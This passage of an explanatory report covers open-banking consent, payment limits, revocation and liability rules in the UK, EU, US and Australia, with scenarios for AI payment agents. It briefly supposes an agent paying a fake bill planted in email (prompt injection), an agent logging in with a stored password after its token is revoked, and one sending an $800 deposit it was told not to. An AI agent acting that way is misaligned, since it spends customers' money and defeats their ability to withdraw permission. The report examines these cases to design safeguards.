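The figures also mix customers who no longer wanted the service with those who missed the request or gave up halfway. The reminder worked for the first group, but the second may have been harmed. In OBIE's examples, an accountant loses access to a client's accounts and files a tax return late, and a service stops moving money to cover an overdraft because the customer forgot to renew.

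### How Britain and the EU relaxed the rule

In November 2021 the FCA separated proving identity from renewing permission. Customers would still prove their identity at the bank when they first connected an app. OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains that they would then reconfirm their consent with the app instead of the bank. The change took effect on 26 March 2022, according to eMarketer's *UK regulator streamlines open banking by axing 90-day re-authentication mandate*.

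Plaid had argued for this separation, saying that PSD2 confused checking who customers are with asking what they want. Plaid stood to gain from fewer checks, but it was right that the two are different, because a customer can give a fingerprint without remembering what the app collects.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, thought it safest for customers to give consent directly to the bank that holds the data. The company behind an app has an interest in getting customers to agree, and under the British system the bank doesn't see how the company asked them. But only 3 of the 90 responses to the FCA's consultation opposed removing the 90-day check at the bank.

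The EU kept the check at the bank but made it less frequent. The EBA received 1,278 responses to its proposal. Some respondents wanted to keep the 90-day interval because of fraud, while others wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all. The EBA settled on 180 days and required banks to exempt customers from the check between renewals when they access their accounts through a third party. A bank may require the check sooner only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. The changes were due to apply from 25 July 2023 (FIN, *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023*, 2022).

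An industry submission to the EBA, *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, complained that the longer period kept the same "cliff-edge". The app would still lose access on a fixed date unless the customer went back to the bank, which might compete with the app.

| | Who asks | How often | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, original exemption | The bank | At least every 90 days | Proves their identity with two factors |
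| UK since March 2022 | The third party | Every 90 days | Reconfirms consent |
| EU since July 2023 | The bank | Every 180 days | Proves their identity with two factors |
| US rule of 2024, on hold | The third party | At least once a year | Signs a new authorisation |

The British approach suits agents that only read data, because a customer can answer a question in the app without logging in to several banks. For agents that move money, the bank should ask the customer too. Otherwise an agent's provider could extend its power to make payments by designing a screen that people click through without reading.

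### Do customers know what they have agreed to?

There is little direct evidence on how well customers understand open banking permissions. OBIE said it had no specific research on how customers experienced the 90-day renewal, and relied instead on evidence that people abandon online processes with extra steps. But researchers have studied similar permissions elsewhere.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions before the user installed it. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

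People may read even less when the text is longer. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy. In the terms of service, 98% missed a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another about sharing their data with employers and a US intelligence agency.

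Customers also forget what they have approved. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu, Grant and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 432 Google users, of whom 52% remembered giving another company's app access to their account. The researchers then checked accounts with 214 of the participants and found that 67% had at least one such app connected. The two groups differ in size, so the gap is only a rough measure of forgetting.

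A bank's permission screen may do better than these examples, because it is shorter than a privacy policy and people are probably more careful when they see their bank's name. But a regulator shouldn't assume that most customers read it. The American limit on selling data would protect even people who read nothing, unlike a disclosure that the app sells data. Asking customers to renew their permission helps those who forget they gave it, as long as the requests don't come so often that people approve them automatically.

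### A payment permission with limits

Britain's variable recurring payments scheme allows repeated payments of different sizes. The customer approves the payee and the limits once, using strong customer authentication, and the bank checks each later request against that payee and those limits.

Suppose a customer lets a third party pay their energy supplier up to £200 at a time and £500 a month. The third party sends three requests for £180 in the same month.

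| Request | Within £200? | Total for the month if paid | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, £180 | Yes | £180 | Pays |
| Second, £180 | Yes | £360 | Pays |
| Third, £180 | Yes | £540 | Refuses |

The third payment is small enough by itself, but it would take the month's total over £500. The bank would still accept a request for £140 or less. It would refuse any request to pay someone else, however small.

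The definition of a month matters too. The British standard lets the monthly limit follow the calendar or run from the day the customer consents. With a calendar month, a third party could take £500 on 31 January and another £500 on 1 February, in payments of no more than £200. A customer could add a weekly limit to prevent this.

Suppose an AI agent decides when to pay. The supplier sends the same £180 bill twice by mistake, and the agent pays both. Or the supplier misreads the meter and bills the customer £180 instead of £80. Or the agent pays because of a false overdue notice in the customer's email, an example of prompt injection. In each case the payee is correct and the amount is within the limits, so the bank pays.

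The limits cap the loss from wrong bills, though they don't stop the agent from paying a wrong bill that falls within them. In this example, the agent could waste at most £500 a month, or £6,000 over a year if nobody noticed. The fixed payee also makes recovery easier, since the customer can ask an energy company for a refund but may never find a thief.

### When the customer is not there

Strong customer authentication assumes that a person is present to approve the action, so an agent that books a flight while the customer is asleep cannot complete a fingerprint check. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, concludes that the current rules do not suit agents that make several payments for a customer, and that the exemptions help only a little.

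An agent with the customer's password and access to their text messages might pass the check, but passing it would no longer show that the customer was there.

A better solution is for the customer to prove their identity once and give the agent a token with a time limit and a narrow scope. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, suggests that such a token could show that the customer had already passed the identity check. But it notes that the rules do not explicitly provide for this, so firms may need guidance from regulators.

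The bank's fraud checks would have to change too. Many systems treat a rapid series of payments as a sign that someone has taken over the account, but an agent may have a good reason to make several payments within seconds. Freshfields suggests giving the bank the customer's original instruction so the bank can check whether the payments match it. The bank would then also learn more about the customer's life than it normally does from a payment.

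Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could split authorisation into two stages. If a customer gives an agent a budget of £100 a month, the first stage is to establish whether the customer granted that budget, and the second is to check whether each payment falls within it. Variable recurring payments already work this way, but an agent's instructions may contain conditions that are much harder to check than an amount.

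British officials expect customers to approve conditions in advance. In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026), the FCA's chief data officer predicted that people would "encode our preferences, permissions and constraints" instead of clicking to buy. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

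### Signed mandates and delegation credentials

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It records a customer's approval in mandates, which are digitally signed statements that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. The version released that month has three kinds:

- A cart mandate covers an exact purchase. The shop signs the list of items and the price, and the customer then approves and signs it.
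- An intent mandate covers a purchase that the agent will make later. The customer signs the conditions in advance, such as which shops or products are acceptable and when the permission expires.
- A payment mandate tells the payment network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

A cart mandate is much like dynamic linking, but it covers the goods as well as the amount and payee. If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the mandate shows whether the customer approved them. An intent mandate is more like a variable recurring payment, because the customer sets the conditions and the agent acts within them.

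But an intent mandate also contains a description, in ordinary language, of what the customer wants. The agent writes the description and the customer confirms it. Software can check whether the mandate has expired or the shop is on the list, but it can't reliably check whether a hotel is quiet or a jacket is suitable for a wedding. A shop that isn't sure its offer fits can ask for the customer to come back and confirm, though a shop that wants the sale has little reason to.

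*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) covers agents in general, not only those that shop. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most bank APIs, and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links them and specifies what the user allows the agent to do. The user signs this third token, so a bank could check that the customer authorized this particular agent and that the agent's request falls within its permissions.

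South and colleagues also propose that an AI model translate an ordinary instruction into precise rules about what the agent may access. The customer can then review the rules, and the bank or website enforces them instead of interpreting the instruction itself. This makes enforcement much more reliable, but the customer has to notice if the translation is wrong. The studies of Android and Google permissions suggest that many customers would not notice.

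### "Keep my savings earning the best rate"

Suppose a customer has £10,000 in a savings account that pays 3.5% and tells an agent, "Keep my savings earning the best rate." The agent finds an account at another bank that pays 4%, which would earn an extra £50 a year. It also finds one that pays 4.4% but locks the money away for a year, and one that pays 5% for three months and 2% after that.

The instruction leaves open which account is best. The locked account earns the most over a year if the customer leaves the money alone, but it is a bad choice if they need the money for a new boiler in March. The 5% account has the highest rate today, but the customer earns an average of only 2.75% over the year unless the agent moves the money again in time.

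AP2's mandates fit this task poorly because they are designed for purchases, and a transfer between savings accounts involves no shop or shopping cart. A delegation token fits better. Its rules might let the agent move up to £5,000 at a time from this account to other savings accounts in the customer's name for the next six months. The customer could also require the agent to leave £3,000 in this account.

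The bank could check most of these rules. It knows the amount and the remaining balance, and it may be able to compare the name on the receiving account with the customer's. It would have more trouble checking whether the new account allows withdrawals at any time, and it can't check whether the rate is the best. It shouldn't have to judge the rate, since it stands to lose £5,000 in deposits if the customer finds a better offer.

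The choice of payee is the hardest part. A variable recurring payment is fairly safe because the customer fixes the payee beforehand. Here, the customer wants the agent to find a payee they haven't thought of. A list of three approved banks would be safe, but the agent would miss a better rate at a fourth. The rule could instead allow any account in the customer's name at a bank covered by deposit insurance. This would prevent most theft, as long as criminals couldn't easily open accounts in other people's names.

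Even then, permission to transfer money doesn't cover opening the new account, which requires passing the bank's identity checks and accepting its terms. The customer should approve these steps separately, because they create a new contract and may lock up the money. Once the account is open, the agent could move money in and out within the limits.

A signed mandate would also be useful after a mistake. If the agent chose the locked account, the mandate would show whether the customer had ruled that out. But if the customer had signed only the original sentence, the mandate would show little more than that they wanted a good rate.

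### Approve each payment, or set limits first?

Approving each payment gives the customer the most control. They can catch a duplicate bill or a locked savings account before any money moves, which limits alone don't let them do. This works well when payments are few or large. Scalable Capital uses this approach for trades that AI assistants propose.

Asking the customer to approve each payment works less well when an agent makes many payments. An agent that makes 20 a month would ask 240 times a year, and the customer would probably start approving requests without looking. Waiting for approval also removes much of the benefit of having an agent. If the agent finds a cheap fare overnight, the fare may be gone by the time the customer wakes up and approves it.

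With limits set in advance, the customer decides once and the agent can act immediately. But the customer also accepts any mistake the agent makes within those limits, at least until they notice it. Freshfields describes one way to cap the loss, a prepaid "AI wallet" from which the agent can spend without further approval. If the wallet contains £100, the agent can lose at most £100. The wallet would suit shopping better than savings, where the agent has to move much larger sums.

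Combining the two is probably best. The customer would approve any change that increases the agent's power, such as a new payee, a higher limit or an account that locks up money. Routine payments within the limits would go through without further approval. European banks can already do something similar with trusted payees. The customer adds a payee using strong customer authentication, and the bank may then skip that step for later payments to that payee.

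Whoever asks for approval has to describe accurately what the customer is approving. If the agent writes the description, a mistaken agent could ask the customer to approve "a better savings account" without mentioning that it locks up the money for a year. Dynamic linking addresses this for single payments by requiring the bank to protect the amount and payee that the customer sees. A bank could do the same for an agent's permission by showing the customer the limits it will enforce: which account the money can leave, where it can go, how much the agent can move and when the permission ends.

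## How is access taken back?

A customer who wanted to stop one app from screen scraping had to change the bank password, which stopped every other app that used it. The customer then had to give the new password to each app they wanted to keep. Even after the password change, the app and the aggregator kept the transactions they had already copied, and the bank often couldn't tell the customer which companies had them.

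With access tokens, the bank can cut off a single app and knows which company to notify. But only the company that holds the data can delete it.

### What happens when a customer disconnects an app

British customers can cancel at the app or at the bank. Both must provide a permission dashboard, a page that lists connections and lets the customer end them. Open Banking's *AIS Consent Dashboard* (2026), guidance for apps that read accounts, describes what should happen at the app:

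1. The customer finds the connection on the dashboard and presses "Disconnect".
2. The app shows a single screen explaining what will stop working, and the customer confirms.
3. The app stops requesting data and sends the bank a delete request.
4. The bank cancels the permission, so it will refuse any later request that relies on it.
5. The app confirms that the connection has ended and explains what will happen to the data it already has.

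If the customer cancels at the bank instead, the bank stops accepting the app's token and should notify the app. Open Banking's *PSU Notifications* (2026) recommends sending immediate messages, but also lets apps check for cancellations, because no one can require every app to run a system that receives them.

Cancelling at the bank ends the app's access but not necessarily the customer's agreement with the app. The app should therefore ask whether the customer wants to end the agreement too, or end it and tell the customer. Until the app registers the cancellation, its dashboard may still show a working connection. The guidance calls this the most common problem with keeping the bank's and the app's dashboards consistent.

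In the United States the customer may also be able to cancel at the aggregator. Plaid's portal lets people disconnect apps and ask Plaid to delete the data it stores, but it doesn't show connections made through other aggregators, and it can't delete an app's own copy. The 2024 American rule, now on hold, would have required apps to offer a way to cancel. According to the CFPB, aggregators would not have had to offer one, but they would have had to stop collecting data once they were told a customer had canceled.

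### Who tells whom, and who deletes the data?

The table compares four sets of rules. The European row comes from the final text of the Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), and the American row comes mainly from the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*.

| | Who gives notice | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, not yet law | The bank tells the third party about cancellations; the third party tells the bank about new permissions | The third party stops using it and deletes it, but not in the first 48 hours; the customer may choose to let the third party keep it |
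| UK | The third party must tell the bank; the bank should tell the third party | The third party explains what will happen to it and deletes what it no longer needs, "where appropriate" |
| US rule of 2024, on hold | The third party tells the bank, the aggregator and anyone it gave the data to; a bank that offers its own way to cancel tells the third party | The third party stops using and keeping it, unless it still reasonably needs it for the service the customer requested |
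| Australia | The bank and the recipient notify each other | The recipient deletes or de-identifies what it no longer needs; the customer can choose deletion |

The American rule does the most about companies that receive the data secondhand. If a budgeting app had passed transactions to another firm, it would have had to tell that firm about the cancellation, and its contract would have had to make the firm stop using the data too. However, the duty to pass on the notice applies when the app "receives a revocation request from the consumer", so it isn't clear that cancelling at the bank would count.

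The American exception for data that the service still needs is reasonable in some cases. Someone who disconnects one bank may still want to see last year's spending in the app. But the app decides first what it needs, and the customer may never find out. The rule would have let customers ask the app to verify that it had honoured a cancellation, which offers some protection but still relies on the app to report truthfully.

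The EU's 48-hour wait lets customers undo a mistake without losing their history. It is less helpful when someone cancels because an app had a security breach, since the data stays on the app's systems for at least two more days. Article 43, which contains the rule, makes no exception for breaches.

Restoring cancelled access could also be risky if the third party can make payments, because a scammer might persuade the customer to do it. To address a similar danger, the regulation delays increases to payment limits made through an app or by phone for four hours by default, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Article 43 sets no such delay for restoring a permission.

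In Australia, a bank must act on a cancellation as soon as possible and within two business days, according to the government's Consumer Data Right site. A customer who cancels on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday. That may be acceptable for a budgeting app, but it is much too slow for an agent that has begun making strange payments. While a customer is cancelling, the bank must also tell them about their right to have data deleted, as the country's Data Standards Body specifies. This is a good time to mention it, because few people will return later to look for a deletion setting.

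Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has deleted data. In 2022 Plaid settled a privacy lawsuit for $58 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to delete some transaction data belonging to people whose apps had not requested it. Most customers could not have discovered on their own that Plaid held this data.

### What the dashboards show

British banks must show the brand name of each connected app, the account and types of data it can read, and when the permission began and when it ends. They must also keep a history of old connections. Open Banking's *AIS Access Dashboard* (2026) says the dashboard should ideally be no more than two clicks from the home screen. In consumer research, people expected to find it under "settings" rather than "profile", and many didn't understand names such as "Permissions" or "Logins".

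The dashboard can still mislead customers. British customers now renew permissions with the app, which doesn't have to tell the bank, so a bank may list a connection as active after the customer has let it lapse. The guidance therefore recommends showing when the app last received data. Open Banking's *Dashboards Overview* (2025) also notes that cancelling a payment permission may leave read access in place. A customer who stops a service from moving money might reasonably think it can no longer see the account either.

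When a small app works under another firm's licence, the bank must show both names if the licensed firm has supplied the app's name. The same format could show a customer that one AI agent is acting on behalf of another.

The EU regulation would require every bank to provide a dashboard inside its website or app. The dashboard would cover permissions to read data and to make repeated payments, and would show the purpose of each permission and the dates on which the third party accessed the data. Customers could easily spot a budgeting app that had kept reading their account every night after they stopped using the app. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December 2026, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December.

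Australia requires a dashboard at both the bank and the company receiving the data. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says cancelling at the bank must be no more complicated than giving permission was. In the United States, several large banks built dashboards without waiting for a rule. Wells Fargo introduced one called Control Tower in 2018, and JPMorgan's customers can also see and disconnect linked apps. The 2024 rule would have allowed banks to offer dashboards but not required them to.

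### Do customers notice what is still connected?

In a 2021 survey cited by Akoya, 78% of people who used financial apps did not know that an app could keep getting their data after they deleted it. The survey was run by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Large banks also partly own Akoya, and they benefit from worries about outside apps. But the finding fits the study of Google accounts described earlier, which suggested that many people forget which apps they have connected.

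There is little evidence that dashboards solve this problem. According to the British guidance, research by the polling firm Ipsos MORI found dashboards essential for building confidence in open banking. But a cancel button may reassure customers who never press it. The guidance also says that few customers may know the dashboards exist, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people open them or use them to cancel access.

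Notifications might help more than dashboards, because they reach people who would never look for a dashboard. The guidance suggests that banks tell customers when a new app connects, which could also alert someone who didn't approve the connection. A bank could also notify customers about unused permissions, for example by asking once a year about an app that still collects data. But even that might count as prompting a customer to cancel, which the EU regulation forbids banks from doing.

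### Keeping the bank's dashboard neutral

That ban exists because a bank may compete with the apps on its dashboard. It could put a warning beside a rival's name, make the cancel button larger than everything else, or remind customers every week that an outside company can see their money. These tactics could drive customers back to the bank's own services, even if each message is true. The dashboard also shows the bank which rivals its customers use and for what purpose.

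The EU regulation requires the dashboard to be clear, neutral and accurate. Its wording may not discourage people from using third parties, and the bank may not design it to manipulate their choices. The American rule relied on a broader ban on evasion. Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.331 Responding to requests for information*, a bank could offer a reasonable way to cancel a third party's access, but not use it to get around the duty to share data. Cancelling had to end all of that third party's access, so a bank couldn't use this option to leave an app connected but cut off the data that makes it useful.

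Apps have an incentive to make disconnecting difficult. British guidance therefore recommends only one screen between the customer choosing "Disconnect" and the connection ending. It also requires apps to make the options to continue and stop equally prominent when they ask customers to renew.

Neutrality can keep a bank from acting on honest doubts about an AI agent. Under the EU text, the bank can block the agent if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it can't suggest that the customer disconnect an agent that merely seems careless. A regulator could allow such suggestions for specific, documented incidents, as long as the bank applied the same standard to its own assistant.

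### An agent loses its permission at 10:00

Suppose a customer's AI agent can read a bank account and pay bills from it. That agent uses a second agent, run by another company, to look for a cheaper energy contract. The second agent has its own bank token, which the first agent requested for it. The customer becomes uneasy and cancels the first agent's permission on the bank's dashboard.

| Time | What happens | What the bank can do |
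|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The second agent gets a token to read transactions until 10:30 | Record that this token depends on the first agent's permission |
| 9:58 | The first agent orders a £180 payment | Hold it for a fraud check |
| 10:00 | The customer cancels the first agent's permission | Refuse all new requests from the first agent |
| 10:01 | The second agent asks for recent transactions | Refuse, but only if it checks whether the token has been cancelled |
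| 10:05 | The fraud check ends | Make the payment, or ask the customer about it first |
| 10:30 | The second agent's token expires | Refuse it on the expiry time alone |
| Afterwards | Both agents still have transactions in memory | Notify the companies, but not delete the data itself |

The £180 payment may well go through. Under PSD2, a customer generally can't withdraw a payment order once the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The customer may not want to, since the bill could be genuine. The best time to ask is when the customer cancels the agent's access. The bank could then list any pending payments and let the customer try to stop them. It should also list standing orders, because any that the agent set up will normally continue after it loses access.

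Whether the second agent can keep reading the account depends on how the bank checks tokens. Some tokens carry a signed expiry time, and the server that receives one checks only the signature and the clock. This is fast, but a cancelled token still works until it expires. In this example, the second agent could read new transactions for another half hour.

Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the gap. With five-minute tokens, the second agent would lose access by 10:05 at the latest, because the bank would refuse to renew its token after the cancellation. An agent in constant use would need 96 of these tokens over an eight-hour day, instead of ten 50-minute tokens like the one in the example, but software can renew them without bothering the customer.

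Checking for cancellation at every request would close the gap and probably add little work for the bank. The nine large British banks together handled an average of about 1,100 API calls a second in June 2026, and many of those calls already required them to look up an account. A bank that found this too much work could check only before payments and rely on short-lived tokens for reading data.

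Neither measure stops the second agent from using information it already has. It might still sign the customer up for a new energy contract at 10:20, without contacting the bank. To prevent that, the bank has to notify the first agent's provider, which has to notify the second agent's provider. If the first provider checks for cancellations only once an hour, it might not find out until 10:59. Each additional company that checks hourly could add another hour. Agents with payment access should therefore receive cancellations immediately, pass them on and confirm that they have stopped.

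Suddenly cancelling an agent's permission can also cause harm. If the agent has moved the rent money into savings and was due to move it back the next day, the customer may be left without enough in the account to pay the rent. Under British guidance, apps should explain the unintended consequences of a cancellation. An agent's provider could do this by sending the customer a list of unfinished tasks.

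### Data in an agent's memory

An agent's memory may contain copied transactions and notes the agent has written, such as "salary arrives on the 25th". The provider can delete the transactions fairly easily. To delete the notes, it has to know which ones came from the bank account. It could label each note with the permission it depends on, then delete all the notes with that label when the permission ends.

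The EU regulation requires deletion of "the data received" under a permission, which may not include conclusions the agent drew from it. General data protection law may give the customer a separate right to have those conclusions erased. If the provider has trained its AI model on the transactions, removing their influence is much harder. Akoya acknowledges there is no clean technical way to undo what an agent has already processed, though a bank with an API has a record of what it shared.

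### When the agent still has the password

Revoking a token achieves little if the agent can log in as the customer. When the bank refuses its next API request, the agent can open the bank's login page and enter the stored password. It may do this without malice, treating the refusal as a technical fault and looking for another way to finish its task. The British standard lets banks send a reason for a cancellation, so a provider could program its agent to stop if the reason given is that the customer has withdrawn permission.

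An agent that uses only the password never appears on the permission dashboard, so an empty dashboard doesn't prove that nobody has access. Mills reported that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, so the bank may not be able to find the agent either.

Changing the password may not be enough either. Some services keep existing sessions open after a password change, so an agent that has already logged in could keep using the account. The European rule that ends a session after five minutes without activity doesn't help if the agent loads a page every four minutes. If the agent can also read the customer's email and text messages, it may be able to reset the new password.

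A customer who gave an agent their bank password should first stop the agent by shutting down the program or disconnecting it at its provider. A provider such as Meta can delete the stored password and close the browser running on its own computers, though the bank can't confirm that it has. The customer should then use a device the agent doesn't control to change the password, sign out all other sessions and look for new payees or standing orders.

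A bank could combine much of this in one emergency button that cancels every token, ends every session and requires a new password. The customer would have to reconnect any apps they wanted to keep, as they did with screen scraping, but the bank wouldn't need to work out which session belonged to the agent.

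## Who bears the loss when something goes wrong?

If a thief or a faulty app takes money from a European customer's account, the bank generally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It can then claim the money from the third party responsible. American customers also go to their bank first, but they may get nothing back if they gave their password to the company that made the payment. That exception matters for AI agents because many of them log in with the customer's password.

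### Europe: the bank refunds first

PSD2, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), treats a payment as unauthorised if the customer did not consent to it (Article 64). The customer has to report it without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months of the money leaving the account (Article 71). The EBA's *Article 73* page sets out what happens if the payment went through a third party:

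1. The bank refunds the full amount immediately, and by the end of the next business day at the latest.
2. If the third party was responsible, it must compensate the bank as soon as the bank asks.
3. The third party has to prove that its own part of the process worked: that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it.

Article 90 applies much the same procedure to payments that fail, arrive late or otherwise go wrong. The customer never has to work out which company made the mistake. If the customer disputes a payment that involved no third party, the bank has to prove that its systems worked (Article 72). In that case, the bank may delay the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and explains them in writing to the national authority.

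Article 74 limits the customer's loss to €50 when someone uses a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. The customer pays nothing if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment. Unless they acted fraudulently, customers also bear no loss from payments made after they report the theft, or from payments for which their bank did not require strong customer authentication.

However, customers bear the whole loss if they commit fraud, or if they fail to keep their login details safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence. The bank has to supply evidence of this, and a record that someone entered the right password is not necessarily enough.

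### The insurance behind the refund

A bank's claim against a third party is worth little if the third party has no money. The European Union therefore requires third parties that start payments to have insurance or a guarantee that covers these claims before they can get a licence. Third parties that only read accounts must be covered for unauthorised or fraudulent access to the data and for misuse of it.

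The EBA's *Guidelines on Professional Indemnity Insurance under PSD2* (2017) provide a formula for the minimum cover. For a firm that initiates payments, the formula adds amounts based on past refund claims, the number of payments and their total value. The policy can't have an excess that would hinder refunds.

If a firm starts a million payments of €100 each in a year, has no other business and has received no refund claims, it needs at least €1,114,000 of cover. Of this, €116,500 comes from the number of payments and €997,500 from their value. A firm with ten times as many payments needs only €1,789,000, because the percentages in the formula fall as a firm grows.

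The smaller firm's minimum would pay for about 1,400 losses of €800. That is probably enough for occasional mistakes, but one faulty software update could cause that many losses in a day. The formula also doesn't depend on how much freedom the software has. Until customers or banks start making claims, an AI agent that chooses whom to pay needs no more cover than an app that pays only bills the customer has approved.

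According to the EBA's *Question ID 2023_6675*, a firm that can't get insurance may set aside its own money instead, as long as the money matches the minimum and remains available for claims if the firm becomes insolvent.

### The United States: who had the password?

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main American law on electronic payments from consumer accounts. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

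The definition leaves out transfers by a person to whom the customer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of getting into the account). The exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a customer lends a cousin a debit card to buy groceries and the cousin also buys an $800 phone, the customer bears the loss, because the official commentary makes customers fully liable when someone they trusted exceeds the authority they gave.

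Davis Wright Tremaine's 2019 article applied this exception to screen scraping, concluding that customers who gave an aggregator their password were responsible for unauthorised transfers. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, in answers dating from 2021, read the exception more narrowly. If a thief hacks a company that holds the customer's login details, the thief's transfers are unauthorised. A customer whom a scammer tricks into revealing a password has not "furnished" it either.

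The law doesn't let banks make customers give up their Regulation E rights by contract, but some tried to do this to customers who shared their login details, according to the CFPB (2024).

A customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends mainly on how quickly they report it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the customer's liability to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that an access device was lost or stolen. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, they can face unlimited liability for later unauthorised transfers.

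*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that if no access device was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing for unauthorized transfers made before the end of those 60 days.

Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. American law therefore protects a careless customer who is robbed better than European law does, but gives less protection to one who trusted the wrong person. Customers can also wait longer in America, because the bank investigates first and then has one business day to correct any error it finds. The investigation must be reasonable, but in 2019 the CFPB found that one institution had simply rejected disputes from customers who had paid the same merchant before. A bank could use the same excuse if an agent often shops at the same places.

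### Companies that don't hold the account

Regulation E can also make a company responsible for transfers from a bank account it doesn't hold. The CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account* applies when a company issues a customer a card or code to access the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. The company must then investigate errors and bear losses from unauthorised transfers beyond the customer's share. Customers also get more time to report problems, with the limits extended from two business days to four and from 60 days to 90.

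This rule doesn't cover most AI agent providers. It excludes a provider whose agent uses the customer's existing password, because that provider hasn't issued a new means of access to the account. It also excludes a provider that has an agreement with the bank, as one using an approved channel probably would. A provider is more likely to have duties under Regulation E if it gives the customer a new way to pay, such as a digital wallet for the agent to spend from.

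Some banks, commenting on the CFPB's proposed data rule, asked the agency to treat aggregators as service providers under Regulation E. The CFPB refused in the final rule because the change would have made it harder for customers to get their own bank to fix errors. This was a good reason, since a customer who sees a strange payment usually can't tell whether the bank, the aggregator or the app caused it.

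### The gap in the American data rule

The CFPB's 2024 data rule, now on hold, did not specify which company should pay if something went wrong. Banks argued that more data sharing would increase fraud and that they would have to refund customers for other companies' failures. JPMorgan's spokesperson complained that the rule limited banks' power to demand high security standards, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB's 1033 rule sparks ire from banks over data security* (2024).

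Many banks, a trade group for third parties and a consumer advocate wanted the rule to make each company liable for losses from data it held. Some banks also wanted third parties to show they had enough capital or insurance to pay. An aggregator and another third-party group thought existing law was adequate.

The CFPB declined to divide up liability. It said that the rule covered data and did not require banks to let third parties make payments, and that banks had supplied no evidence of how often they faced legal claims over third parties' mistakes, despite years of sharing data. That criticism was fair, but a bank that had refunded a customer still bore the loss if the company behind the app was insolvent and couldn't repay it.

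Private agreements fill part of the gap. The ACH network, which carries direct transfers between American bank accounts, lets a company's bank take money from a customer's account. The company's bank guarantees that the customer authorised the payment, and if the customer didn't, it has to compensate the customer's bank, including for legal costs.

Large banks also rely on their own contracts with aggregators. The Clearing House, the payments company owned by large banks, has published a model data-sharing agreement for banks that lack the resources to negotiate one from scratch.

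Banks and third parties told the CFPB that contracts have limits. Contracts are expensive to negotiate and enforce, and the largest banks tend to get the best terms. A bank may also have no contract with the app that lost the data, only with the aggregator that supplied it.

### One $800 loss, four ways

Suppose a customer loses $800, or €800 in Europe, and reports it within 60 days of the bank statement. The table shows how much the customer might have to bear. The European column assumes that the customer did not commit fraud.

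| What happened | Customer's share in the EU | Customer's share in the US | Is the law settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password from an aggregator | Usually nothing | Usually $50 at most if reported promptly, otherwise up to $500 | Mostly |
| An app's software error makes it pay the rent twice | Nothing | Nothing or $800, depending on how the app paid | Mostly in the EU, less so in the US |
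| An agent with the password exceeds its instructions | Nothing or €800 | Probably $800 | No, though the US rule for human helpers is clear |
| A web page misleads an agent on a sanctioned channel | Nothing or €800 | Nothing or $800 | No |

In the first case, the thief uses the stolen password to log in to the bank and transfer the money out. The European bank refunds the customer. Since the thief did not pay through a third party, the bank can't use the compensation rule in Article 73, but it can use Article 92, which gives it a broader claim against another payment firm responsible for the loss. The aggregator's compulsory insurance should cover that claim.

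An American customer's share of the loss depends on the dates. Suppose a customer learns of the theft on Monday and tells the bank on Friday. If the money left on Tuesday, the customer owes at most $50, and the bank bears $750. If it left on Thursday, the customer owes up to $500, provided the bank can show that a report by Wednesday night would have prevented the payment. The bank can try to recover its share from the aggregator, but the ACH guarantee won't help because the customer's own bank sent the money.

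In the second case, a faulty rent app pays the landlord twice, and the landlord won't return the extra $800. The European customer consented to only one payment, so the bank refunds the other. Because the app's provider can't prove that its software worked, it then has to compensate the bank.

In the United States, the outcome depends on how the app made the payment. If it logged in with the customer's password, its provider is much like the cousin with the debit card, and the customer may have to bear the $800 loss or sue the provider. If the app used an ACH debit, the second payment was probably unauthorised. The customer would then owe nothing, and the bank could recover the money from the app's bank. The CFPB also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error, but it is unclear whether that includes a payment the bank carried out as instructed.

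### When an agent makes the payment

In the third case, a customer gives an agent their bank password and asks it to find a holiday flat, but not to book one. The agent sends an $800 deposit anyway, and the owner keeps it.

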